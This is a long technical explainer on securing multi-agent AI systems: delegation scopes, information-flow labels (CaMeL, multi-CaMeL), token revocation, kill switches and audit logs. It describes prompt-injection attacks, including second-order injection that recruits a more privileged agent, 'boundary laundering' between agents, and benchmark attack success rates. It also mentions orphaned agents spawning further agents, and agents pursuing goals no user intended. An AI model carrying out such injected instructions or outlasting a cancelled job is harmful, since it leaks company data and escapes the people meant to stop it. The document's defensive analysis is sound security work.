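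An agent with few rights can also do harm by getting a more powerful agent to act. The Hacker News (2025) reported a case in Now Assist, an AI platform from the business software company ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that the platform's default settings let agents discover one another and pass on work. Even with the platform's protection features on, hostile text that reached one agent could lead it to recruit another with greater privileges, which could then copy or change company records. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* compares the recruiting agent to a disloyal employee.

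Costello called this "expected behavior" under the default settings, not a bug in the AI. AppOmni recommends that people supervise agents' actions, disable the settings that let agents override this supervision, and isolate agents with different duties. It also recommends its own monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the other measures don't depend on that product. As with the finance agent that could already pay suppliers, narrower tokens wouldn't help if the second agent used its own standing rights. The intersection rule would help, because it would limit the second agent to what both agents may do.

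### Pooled permissions

Maya's agents can leak data without recruiting a more powerful agent. Reader 7 can see bank details, and the mail agent can write to the auditor. Neither permission is dangerous alone, but the coordinator connects the two agents, so together they can send the bank details to the auditor.

Companies have long used separation of duty to address a similar problem with people. The clerk who enters a new supplier may not also approve payments to it, so fraud requires two people to cooperate. The static form bars anyone from holding both roles, while the dynamic form lets one person hold both but not use them in the same session.

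Separation of duty protects Maya's company less when the two parties are agents. Two clerks have their own judgement and reasons to refuse, and a clerk who proposes fraud to a colleague risks being reported. The reader and the mail agent may run on the same model, and both do what the coordinator tells them. Separate identities give them separate permissions but don't make them independent.

The Chinese Wall model, which Brewer and Nash developed for firms with competing clients, makes access depend on history. A consultant may start with either of two rival banks, but once she has read one bank's files, she can't open the other's. Suppose suppliers 7 and 12 are competitors. A wall around each reader would keep reader 7 out of folder 12, which it never needed, but the coordinator would still receive notes from both readers. And if an agent's history blocks it from a folder, its parent can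 create a new agent with no history. The system therefore has to keep one history for the whole job instead of a separate one for each agent.

Combining information can also cause harm, even if no message leaves the company. Each of the 40 readers may report one supplier's prices, but the combined reports show which supplier charges the company least and how much room the others have to negotiate. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old database problem, in which someone can work out a protected fact from several harmless queries. They reviewed ten families of mechanisms and found none that limited an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task required.

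### Shared histories and budgets in *Bounded Agents*

In Muruaga's design, the gateway keeps one record for the whole job, which the agents can't edit. It contains the chain of agents, the actions taken so far, the remaining budgets and a description of the task. Each agent's scope lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with combinations of actions that the policy forbids. When an agent delegates, the child gets only the permissions that both its parent's scope and its own role allow, and the forbidden combinations from both apply to it.

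Suppose the company forbids the combination "read confidential data" and "send outside". After reader 7 opens its first invoice, the gateway adds "read confidential data" to the job's history. If the mail agent then tries to send an outside message, the gateway finds "read confidential data" in the history and blocks the message, even though the mail agent has read nothing itself.

This rule would also stop the job that Maya asked for, because sending the auditor a summary of confidential invoices is this combination. Muruaga allows the task description to exempt a pair if someone fixes the exemption before the job starts. But with that exemption, the rule no longer protects against a bad message. It might be better to give the mail agent a tool that can write only to the auditor, and to treat its use as a separate type of action. The company could then permit that action and keep the ban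 on all other outside mail. The contents of the message to the auditor would still need a separate check.

An agent can also get around a ban on pairs of actions by adding a step. It might copy confidential data into an ordinary file and then send that file to a colleague. To prevent this, the gateway can forbid a longer sequence, such as read, write, send, even if other actions come in between. Task descriptions can't exempt a sequence from this ban.

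The budgets limit quantities, including the number of irreversible actions, the depth of delegation, computing cost and a total for potential damage, called the blast radius. For the last of these, the company assigns a damage score to each resource. An agent can then reach:

resources in its scope ∩ resources whose score ≤ ceiling − amount already used

Suppose the ceiling is 1.0, the payroll folder scores 0.8 and the agents have used 0.3. Only 0.7 remains, so no agent can open the folder, even one whose scope includes it. A child agent's scope and ceiling can't exceed its parent's, and the child inherits the amount its parent has used. Muruaga proves from this that no child can reach a resource that its parent can't.

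The proof covers a single line of descent, not siblings. As with AIP's spending limits, 40 readers with separate accounts could together exceed the total, so the gateway has to charge them all to one account. Zhou and Zhang point out that it must check the balance and reserve an amount in one indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last of it. They also note that if the mail service doesn't reply, the gateway can't determine whether the auditor got the message. Releasing the reservation might let the agent send a second message, but holding it might mean that none is delivered. Ordinary software can retry a request with the same identifier so the service recognises the duplicate, but an agent may rewrite the message or switch to another tool.

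### What the composition result assumes

Muruaga also proves that if every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list of forbidden combinations, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. The proof is that when an agent requests the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses.

The proof assumes that the list of pairs is complete, that it doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. The last assumption matters with 41 agents. If reader 7 and the mail agent make requests at the same moment, the gateway could check both against the old history and allow both.

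Completeness is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because someone has to think of every harmful combination. Muruaga measured the effect of an omission on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 544 attempts to steal data. None succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair.

In a separate test on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. This tests the gateway without depending on whether a particular model resists the attack:

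| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out, in the four types of workplace | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. If the user had asked for a calendar event, for example, the gateway couldn't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's. The other four succeeded because a pair was missing from the list. The gateway also lowered the agents' task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points under strict rules and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

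These results are good evidence that a gateway can stop known combinations whatever the model does. They are weaker evidence that it can stop a determined attacker, because Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks and the benchmark attacks didn't adjust to refusals. The history also covers only one session. An agent that reads invoices on Monday and sends mail in a new session on Tuesday starts the second session with an empty history, and Muruaga's tests confirmed that the gateway allows this.

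### Labels that follow the data

A history of actions is a crude guide to what a message contains. Once a reader has opened an invoice, the gateway treats every outside message as suspect, even one that only asks the auditor for a meeting. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to the data. A confidentiality label records who may see a piece of data, and an integrity label records how far the system may trust it. When a program combines several pieces, the result has to carry the restrictions of all of them:

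people who may read the summary = readers of invoice 1 ∩ readers of invoice 2 ∩ …

If the auditor is allowed to see 39 suppliers' invoices but not the fortieth's, the auditor is not allowed to see a summary of all 40. Someone with the right authority can make an exception, which is called declassification. For example, the company might let the auditor see totals but not account numbers.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. It uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes the plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call any tools. For one supplier, the plan might be:

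```python
scan  = read_invoice(supplier=7)
total = quarantined_model("Find the invoice total", scan)
send_mail(to=AUDITOR, body=total)
```

An interpreter runs this program line by line. An instruction hidden in the scan may cause the quarantined model to return a false total, but it can't add a line that sends mail to someone else, because the program is already written. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. If the program took the recipient's address from the scan, the policy could reject the call because a supplier had provided the address.

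According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo in the first tests and completed about as many tasks as before, but those tests involved a single agent.

### Why CaMeL's protection fails between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one CaMeL agent calls another. Each agent treats the message from its parent as a trusted request from its user. Suppose the coordinator puts reader 7's notes into its instructions to the mail agent. The notes never reach the coordinator's own planning model, so the coordinator's plan is safe. But the mail agent's planning model receives them as part of its instructions, so a supplier's text in the notes can change the mail agent's plan.

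Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They demonstrated it with three agents that each used CaMeL correctly. They also proved that if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and its agents can pass results on freely, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

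The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into a message and variables. The message contains the instructions and must not depend on anything a tool returned. The variables contain the data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. For example, the coordinator would pass the summary as a variable, with a message telling the mail agent to send it to the auditor. The interpreter rejects the call if the message includes data from a tool. Variables keep their labels when they are passed, so the mail agent's interpreter can apply the same restrictions as the coordinator's.

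Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded | Worst result for any model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used the boundary between them. Results also varied by model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Because their tests used no policies on data labels, they show that outsiders couldn't change the agents' plans but don't show whether confidential data stayed inside the company.

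The newer tests also found a larger drop in task completion than the early single-agent results suggested. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to write plans that allow for more possibilities.

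Most of the failures happened because the agents had to plan before they saw the data. As in the credit note example, a reader that finds a reference to the note can't open it unless its plan already included that step. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the parent used without detecting the mismatch.

Even with Multi-CaMeL's guarantee, untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps an agent takes. If the plan is to pay invoices marked "approved" and query the rest, a supplier can try to trigger payment by writing "approved" on its invoice. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about yes-or-no answers. Such an answer carries almost no information, but it can determine whether a confidential report leaves the company, so the system must check that the answer's source has the authority to make that decision.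 Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that the interpreter they built on can miss some indirect influences, in which case it may treat tainted data as trusted. Their proof covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent, so two readers that share a converter would need further rules.

### Harmful uses of a permitted action

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem access control can solve. Muruaga argues that the damage from prompt injection depends largely on how a system grants authority, because an agent that can't combine reading with sending can't leak data, regardless of how the injection affects its model. The OpenID Foundation makes the related argument that even a model that resisted every injection would be a risk if it had too many privileges or used credentials that nobody could audit.

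Muruaga's own results include the main counterevidence. Of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that do harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded with the complete list of forbidden pairs, because each needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Muruaga leaves these cases to other defences, such as checks on the inputs of each call. The OpenID Foundation also notes that an agent may pursue a goal its user never intended even when no attacker is involved. There may then be no hostile text to isolate or untrusted label to detect.

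Surapani and colleagues want both better training, which makes models propose fewer harmful actions, and checks outside the model, which block many of the rest. But they point out that research on authorisation, which covers how to limit what an agent can do, has developed separately from research on alignment, which covers how to influence what it will attempt. Researchers in neither field have established what they may assume about the other.

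Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone can describe the harmful use in advance in terms a program can check. This is often possible for a payment, because a program can compare the account number with an approved list and the amount with the invoice. It is only partly possible for Maya's summary, because a program can check the recipient, look for account numbers and add up the totals, but can't reliably detect whether the summary plays down a suspicious pattern the auditor needs to know about. Maya could read the summary before it goes out, since there is only one each quarter, but she couldn't read every message in a job with 781 agents.

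## Withdrawing authority from agents already at work

Suppose Maya notices at 09:04 that the coordinator is checking the wrong quarter, and she clicks "Cancel". By then, 40 readers hold valid tokens, and reader 7 has already asked a converter for help. The company can end their access in four ways, none of which can replace another.

| Act | What changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A token expires | Services reject that token | The agent can request a new one |
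| The authorisation server revokes a token | The server lists the token as invalid | Services that don't ask the server still accept it |
| An administrator removes a permission | The server leaves it out of new tokens | Existing tokens still contain it |
| The platform stops an agent | Its program no longer runs | Copied tokens still work, and its sub-agents keep running |

If the server revokes reader 7's token but leaves its permission in place, the reader can get another token a second later. If the platform stops the reader but nobody revokes its bearer token, anyone who copied the token from the reader's logs can keep using it. A reader with no valid token may still be running, and can pass the notes it has taken to other agents. To cancel the job properly, the company should remove the permissions first, so that no agent can get new tokens, then revoke the existing tokens and stop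 the agents.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many access tokens are self-contained. With these tokens, the invoice store checks the signature and expiry time itself and never contacts the authorisation server, so revoking a token at the server has no effect on the store. If a token has a lifetime T of ten minutes and the server revokes it one second after issuing it, the store will accept it for almost ten more minutes. A reader finishes its work in three minutes, so revocation would not stop it.

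Delegation can make the delay longer. Suppose the company withdraws Maya's grant just after 09:00, but the authorisation server doesn't check the grant when an agent exchanges its token for another agent's. Each agent in a chain of four could then wait until its own token has almost expired before passing its authority on:

| Agent | Gets its token | Token expires |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 09:00 | 09:10 |
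| Reader 7 | Just before 09:10 | 09:20 |
| Converter | Just before 09:20 | 09:30 |
| The converter's helper | Just before 09:30 | 09:40 |

With d agents in the chain, including the coordinator, access can last for up to:

d × T = 4 × 10 minutes = 40 minutes

Kumar's draft requires that a child's token expire no later than its parent's. Under that rule, all four tokens expire by 09:10 and the limit returns to T. A reader created at 09:09 then gets a token for only one minute. To give the reader more time, the coordinator must first renew its own token, and the server can check Maya's grant then. Without that check, an agent that can renew its own token can keep its access indefinitely, however short-lived each token is.

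Ten minutes is also longer for software than for a person. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a paper on withdrawing delegations between agents, suggest counting the operations that an agent can still perform:

operations = rate × (token lifetime + delay in delivering the revocation)

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Whether they are good enough depends on how much an agent can do before its credential expires. An agent that opens two files a second, with a ten-minute token and a five-second delay, could open 2 × 605 = 1,210 files after the company decided to stop it. Ten minutes may be tolerable for an agent that can only read one folder, but an agent that can pay suppliers could do serious harm with a single request.

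### Asking the server or waiting for a message

The store can close most of this gap by checking with the authorisation server that a token is still active before accepting each request. OAuth calls this token introspection. If 40 readers open 50 files each, the store must make 2,000 checks. If the server fails, the store must either refuse every request or accept tokens it can't check. Caching each result for, say, 30 seconds reduces the load but may delay a revocation by up to 30 seconds.

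The delegation-chain draft by Liu and colleagues suggests that a store can detect a withdrawn delegation by checking the token for every step in the chain, so each request from the converter needs three checks. The draft acknowledges that this may be impractical across organisations or at high volume, and lets stores rely on short lifetimes and notifications instead. It is less clear about Maya's original authorisation. It requires stores to verify that the authorisation is still valid, but elsewhere it accepts short lifetimes alone as a way to detect revocation, and a store that relied on those alone would never do that verification.

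Notifications travel in the opposite direction, from the login system to the service. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a service such as the invoice store subscribes to security events from another system, such as the company's login system. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of these events, including the end of a session and a change to a user's credentials. When the security team ends Maya's session, the login system sends the store a signed message, and the store finds and closes her open sessions.

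This adds much less overhead than a check on every request, but each service needs software to receive the events and match them to its own records. If an event identifies only Maya, the store has no basis for choosing between stopping one job and stopping everything she has running. If it identifies reader 7, the store needs a record of which sessions belong to that reader. Messages can also arrive late or get lost, so tokens still need a short lifetime as a fallback.

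Kasselman and colleagues make subscription optional. A service that receives a revocation event must stop using any cached decisions and tokens that the event invalidates. It must also enforce the change "without undue delay", though the draft gives no figure in seconds. For lesser events, such as a rise in risk, the service can reduce an agent's privileges or evaluate its policy again instead of cutting off access entirely.

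### Whether revoking a parent should revoke its children

Whether to withdraw a child agent's authority depends on why its parent lost its own. If an attacker has taken over the coordinator, every agent it created since then is suspect, and the company should withdraw authority from them all. If reader 7 has finished its work, its converter may still need access. A system that records only "identity deleted" can't distinguish these cases, so it needs separate states for finished and revoked agents.

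The draft by Liu and colleagues distinguishes withdrawing a delegation from revoking a single token. When the coordinator withdraws its delegation to reader 7, every token derived from that delegation becomes invalid, including the converter's. The server can also revoke only reader 7's own token, but this affects no other token, so an administrator who chose this option after discovering an attack would leave the converter with working access.

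Revocation is harder still when agents share a sub-agent. Suppose readers 7 and 12 delegate to the same converter, and the company then withdraws reader 7's delegation. If the system revokes everything below reader 7, it also stops the converter's work for reader 12. If it leaves the converter alone, the converter may keep access to folder 7.

VERA treats each delegation as an arrow, or edge, in a graph G that starts from a trusted source of authority. An agent is active if at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it. When someone withdraws edge e, the agents that should lose their authority are:

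reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e)

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents that some valid path leads to, and ∖ removes the members of the set on its right from the set on its left. The converter stays active because the path through reader 12 is still valid. However, the calculation has to be done separately for each permission, because the converter should keep its access to the scan in folder 12 but lose access to the scan in folder 7, for which no path remains.

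A program has to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If the company withdraws both readers' delegations, the converter should lose all its authority. But a program that considers each withdrawal separately finds a remaining path through the other reader each time, so it revokes nothing from the converter. In tests on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

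Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent, so sharing isn't an exotic case, although they chose the workflows themselves. They then compared ways of withdrawing a single delegation:

| Method | Shared agents correctly kept | Withdrawals with exactly the right result |
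|---|---|---|
| VERA | 320 of 320 | 100% |
| Revoke the child and everything below it | 0 of 320 | 35.7% |

A third method revoked only the agents belonging to the organisation making the withdrawal, and was exact in 49.0% of cases. It left some agents active in all 880 cases where agents in another organisation should also have lost their authority. VERA's perfect score is limited evidence in its favour, because its own rule defines the right answer and the 20 repeats added no new workflows. The comparison is more useful for measuring how badly the simpler methods do.

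VERA lets a service verify the result without asking a central server. The organisation running the parent signs each delegation, and the organisation running the child signs a list of all the delegations the child has accepted. A dishonest administrator therefore can't disable the converter by leaving reader 12 out of the evidence. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the signed proof took 464 milliseconds. The service does this work when it receives a revocation, not at every tool call.

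The method treats any one parent's authority as sufficient, so it gives the wrong answer if both Maya and her manager have to approve an action and one of them withdraws. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so a service that hasn't received one will accept an outdated graph as valid.

Companies could avoid some of this by giving the converter a separate token for each parent, so that withdrawing reader 7's delegation would invalidate only one token. VERA matters more where the system grants the converter access as an agent, whichever reader it is working for.

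### Orphans, queued messages and copied data

If the coordinator crashes at 09:04, the readers can carry on because nobody has revoked their authority. Similarly, when a parent process ends in Unix, its children keep running and the operating system assigns them to another process. An orphaned reader will probably finish and find nobody to receive its notes, but an agent with a less definite goal might keep looking for suppliers to check and create more agents to help.

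One remedy is a lease, which gives a sub-agent authority for a short period, such as one minute. The parent must keep renewing the lease, so if the coordinator crashes, the readers lose their access within a minute. But a brief network failure can also stop 40 healthy readers. The platform could instead assign orphaned sub-agents to a supervisor program that checks whether Maya's job is still active and decides which of them may finish.

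Some actions no longer depend on any agent. Suppose the mail agent places the summary in a queue for delivery at six o'clock, and Maya cancels the job at noon. The mail agent may have stopped hours ago, and the mail server will send the message with its own credentials. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that the effect of revocation has to depend on how far an operation has progressed:

- **Before the request:** the company can block it by withdrawing access.
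- **After the request:** the service carrying it out has to cooperate, for example by removing the message from its queue.
- **After delivery:** revocation can't recall the information.

They also suggest recording which version of the grant authorised each operation. If Maya changes the auditor's address, a mail server that can recheck the grant just before delivery could hold any message that an agent queued under the old version. Services differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate or report whether a request succeeded, so the company can promise only what its services support. Revoking the grant prevents a second attempt to send an unconfirmed message but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded.

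Copies of data are harder to withdraw than access to it. By 09:04, the readers' notes contain invoice data, the coordinator has some of those notes, and the converter may have saved a scan in a temporary file. Revoking access to folder 7 prevents further reading but doesn't delete these copies. If the company has recorded where they came from, it can still control the ones inside its own systems, for example by blocking their release or deleting them when the job ends.

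### Jobs that outlast Maya's login

Some jobs should continue after the user logs off. Maya might ask the coordinator to watch for corrected invoices for six months, for example. OAuth usually allows this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens while the user is away. To cut off the program, the company then has to revoke the refresh token as well, or the program will replace each access token that expires.

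A safer design stores Maya's authorisation as a separate record with its own end date. Before every renewal, the server checks whether the record is still valid, whether Maya still works for the company, and what she may access now. If she moves to payroll in March and loses access to her 40 supplier folders, the coordinator loses access at its next renewal, even if nobody cancels the job.

If Maya leaves the company, the coordinator loses all its access, because an agent may do only what both it and its user may do. That is the right default, though it may be inconvenient. Keeping her account open so that the job can continue would defeat the purpose of the leaver process, and the logs would show actions by someone who no longer works there. Her successor should authorise the job again under his own name. If he has access to only 35 of the 40 folders, the company also has to remove the other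 five suppliers' data from the coordinator's notes before he sees the notes.

Jobs that belong to a department, such as the nightly search for duplicate invoices, can run on the agent's own permissions. The agent then needs an equivalent of the leaver process. One experimental proposal would extend the SCIM account standard with a record for each agent. When the company retires an agent, deleting its record would signal every connected system to remove the agent's access. This would suit an agent that works for years, but it would be slow and cumbersome for reader agents that last three minutes.

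### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft, a maker of sales software, offered an AI chat agent for company websites called Drift. Customers used OAuth to give Drift long-running access to other services, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In a large theft in 2025, attackers took the tokens for these connections from Drift's cloud systems, according to Salesloft's account of the investigation by the security company Mandiant.

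Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18, 2025, to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

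On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google later revoked the tokens for the email connection and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

Stopping the chat agent alone would not have ended the theft, because the attackers could use Drift's tokens without Drift running. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have ended it either, because the attackers could use a stolen refresh token to get new ones. Tokens tied to a private key would have been harder to use elsewhere, unless the attackers could steal the key from the same place.

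The delay was also much longer than the 40 minutes in the earlier calculation. Twelve days passed between the first reported use of the tokens and their revocation, so earlier detection would have helped far more than faster revocation. Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable the keys in the exported data. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in that data and had to replace them all.

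### Stopping the agents themselves

Sometimes a company needs to stop an agent from choosing further actions, whatever access tokens it holds. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks jobs that use models in the company's research and can stop them. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in this check, similar to the invoice store's 30-second cache. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If Control Room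 fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default, so an outage also interrupts legitimate research.

Maya's company could do something similar by sending all of its agents' model requests through one gateway and giving the whole job a single identifier. One order would then stop the coordinator, the readers and any orphans from getting new instructions, without anyone having to work out which agent created which. The order would miss an agent that used another company's model through a different route. It also wouldn't interrupt a tool call already in progress, so a reader that had started a program to download its folder could lose access to its model at 09:05 while the download continued.

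## Tracing actions to people and dealing with agents from other organisations

Suppose nobody cancels Maya's job, and a week after it finishes the auditor reports that the summary contained supplier 7's bank details. The company has to find out which agent sent them, who permitted it and how the details got into the message. None of the agents is still running, and if 40 readers each opened 50 files, the invoice store's log has 2,000 entries for the job.

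### What the log has to contain

Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for audit records. For the mail agent's message to the auditor, these could read:

| Required information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent | /finance/mail-agent-5821 |
| Person or system it acts for | Maya |
| Resource or tool | Outgoing mail service |
| Action and decision | Send one message to the auditor: allowed |
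| Time and request identifier | 09:20 UTC, January 5, 2027; job 5821 |
| Risk information behind the decision | Credential check passed, no alerts |
| Later changes to access, and their cause | Permission withdrawn at 09:21 because the job had ended |

These entries show that the mail agent sent a message for Maya. They don't identify the coordinator, because the minimum log entry doesn't include an agent's parent. The draft only recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain of a task. An investigator can use the job number to find other entries from the same job, but the required log covers only authorisation decisions and later changes to access. If the coordinator starts the mail agent inside its own process, there may be no authorisation decision, and therefore no log entry for the mail agent's creation.

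The company should therefore log the creation of each agent separately, with the parent's identifier, the child's permissions and the instructions it received. For the message, it should keep a fingerprint of the summary and a list of the notes used in it. An investigator could then confirm that the auditor's copy is the one the mail agent sent, trace the bank details to reader 7's notes, and find the invoice that reader 7 had opened. The mail service and the platform that launches agents should write these entries. A model can also explain its own actions, but an injected instruction could influence that explanation.

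### Attribution, authority and responsibility

Attribution means establishing which agent acted. Authority concerns who permitted the action, and responsibility concerns who answers for the result.

A complete chain shows which agent acted and on whose authority. The mail agent used a key that no other agent held, the coordinator created the mail agent from a template that an administrator had approved, and Maya had authorised the coordinator. If several agents share an identity, the log can't even show which of them acted.

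Responsibility is harder to assign, because the chain doesn't show what anyone involved knew or could reasonably have prevented. Maya asked for a summary and didn't know that reader 7 existed. The engineers who run the coordinator let the readers' notes into the summary unchecked. The administrator's template limited the recipient but not the content, and the supplier may have hidden an instruction in its invoice.

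Proposals differ on who should be responsible for an agent's actions. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, would have the company name a liable person or team when it registers an agent. AEGIS (2026), a project that develops access rules for agents, places accountability on the principal that delegated the work. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) calls for a chain back to a responsible legal person, which can be an organisation. Under these proposals, responsibility for the leaked bank details could fall on the coordinator's engineering team, Maya and the company respectively. Naming an owner in advance at least tells the auditor whom to contact. A log can record whichever party the company has chosen, but the choice is a matter of policy and, after serious damage, of law.

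The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, wants records to separate what a person intended from what an agent did, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the group's comments to NIST. The company could do this by keeping Maya's original request, which would show that she never asked for bank details.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

An insider who caused the leak might try to delete the evidence. Kasselman and colleagues require records in which tampering is evident, but leave the method open. SpruceID suggests logs that allow additions but no changes. One common way to build such a log is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

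fingerprint 500 = hash(entry 500, fingerprint 499)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later entry. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as the auditor. The method can't reveal an action that no service logged or an entry that was false from the start.

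A log this detailed also describes Maya's working day and her suppliers' business. The AIMS draft advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, and tells companies to minimise personal information in tokens. A permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. The company can reduce this conflict by storing names and message texts separately and putting only random reference numbers in the linked log. It can then delete the personal details without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

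### Getting a token from another organisation

Now suppose the auditor's firm wants the summary uploaded to its client portal instead of mailed. The portal accepts only tokens from the firm's own authorisation server, which has no record of the mail agent. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, bridge the gap with a signed grant that one organisation's server issues and the other's accepts:

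1. The mail agent finds out which authorisation server the portal relies on.
2. It sends its current token to its own company's server and asks for a grant addressed to the firm's server.
3. The company's server checks the request against its policy and returns a signed grant.
4. The mail agent presents the grant to the firm's server.
5. The firm's server checks the signature and the address, works out which person the grant refers to, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
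6. The mail agent uses this token to upload the summary.

The firm needs the company's public key and must accept the company's authority to issue such grants. It also relies on the company to have logged Maya in properly and to have checked the agent. The company relies on the firm to respect the limits in the grant and to handle Maya's information properly. The portal needs to trust only its own authorisation server.

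The grant is normally a bearer token, so a thief could exchange it for access. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest short lifetimes (60 seconds in their examples), single use and a check on the client's identity. They also recommend addressing the grant to one server, so that the firm's server can't present it to a third organisation. The firm shouldn't issue a refresh token, because the mail agent could use it to renew its access after Maya had lost hers.

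Both servers can change the information that travels with the request. The company's server might replace Maya's internal user name with her portal user name and leave out the 40 readers, which the firm doesn't need to know about. This protects privacy but splits the audit trail. The company's log records the readers and the firm's log records the upload, so an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both to link the two. The organisations must also agree on what the permissions mean.

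The firm may also refuse clients it hasn't registered, which is awkward when the company creates a new mail agent every quarter. The company's authorisation server can then request the token on the agent's behalf, so the firm has to register only that server. The server can pass on the mail agent's public key so that the token works only for an agent with the matching private key.

### Using the company login as a bridge

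Many companies have single sign-on, where employees log in to outside services through one company system, the identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend this arrangement from people's logins to programs that act for them:

1. Maya logs in to the coordinator's application through the identity provider, and the application receives a signed statement of who she is.
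2. The application sends this statement to the identity provider and requests a grant for the outside service.
3. The identity provider checks whether the company allows this connection, then signs a grant that names Maya, the application and the service's authorisation server.
4. The application exchanges the grant at that server for an access token. The server finds Maya's local account and can narrow or refuse the request.
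5. The application uses the token at the service.

Maya doesn't see a second consent screen. The service must already trust the company's identity provider to log people in, and must also rely on it for delegated access. The company has to trust the application to act for its employees. This approach suits a hosted invoice service that Maya already opens with her company login. If she has a separate password for the auditor's portal, the audit firm would first have to configure the portal to trust her company's identity provider.

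The grant identifies the application but doesn't have to identify the sub-agent. A client may send a token for the agent that is acting, but Parecki and colleagues don't define how the identity provider should check it or whether the grant should name that agent. They warn that a client could combine Maya's genuine statement with an unrelated agent's token, similar to the splicing attack on token exchange. They also forbid reusing a grant at a different authorisation server, so each further organisation requires a new grant or another mechanism. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that would carry evidence of the delegation chain into the next exchange without another login.

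Both methods have reached products. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, a page from the IETF's steering group (IESG) that includes a draft approval notice, lists implementations in Keycloak 26.5 and from Ping Identity, Okta and Auth0, plus some building blocks from WSO2. The Okta and Auth0 entries refer to Cross-App Access, the informal name for the assertion grant. The list doesn't show how many companies have turned the software on, and a connection works only if both sides support it.

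The chaining draft is close to becoming a standard. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that the steering group has approved it, and the status page for the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, last updated in August, shows it waiting for an editor. The assertion grant is less advanced. Parecki (2026) wrote that the May version drew on feedback from several implementers. That version was due to expire on November 22 unless renewed.

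### Agent Cards in A2A

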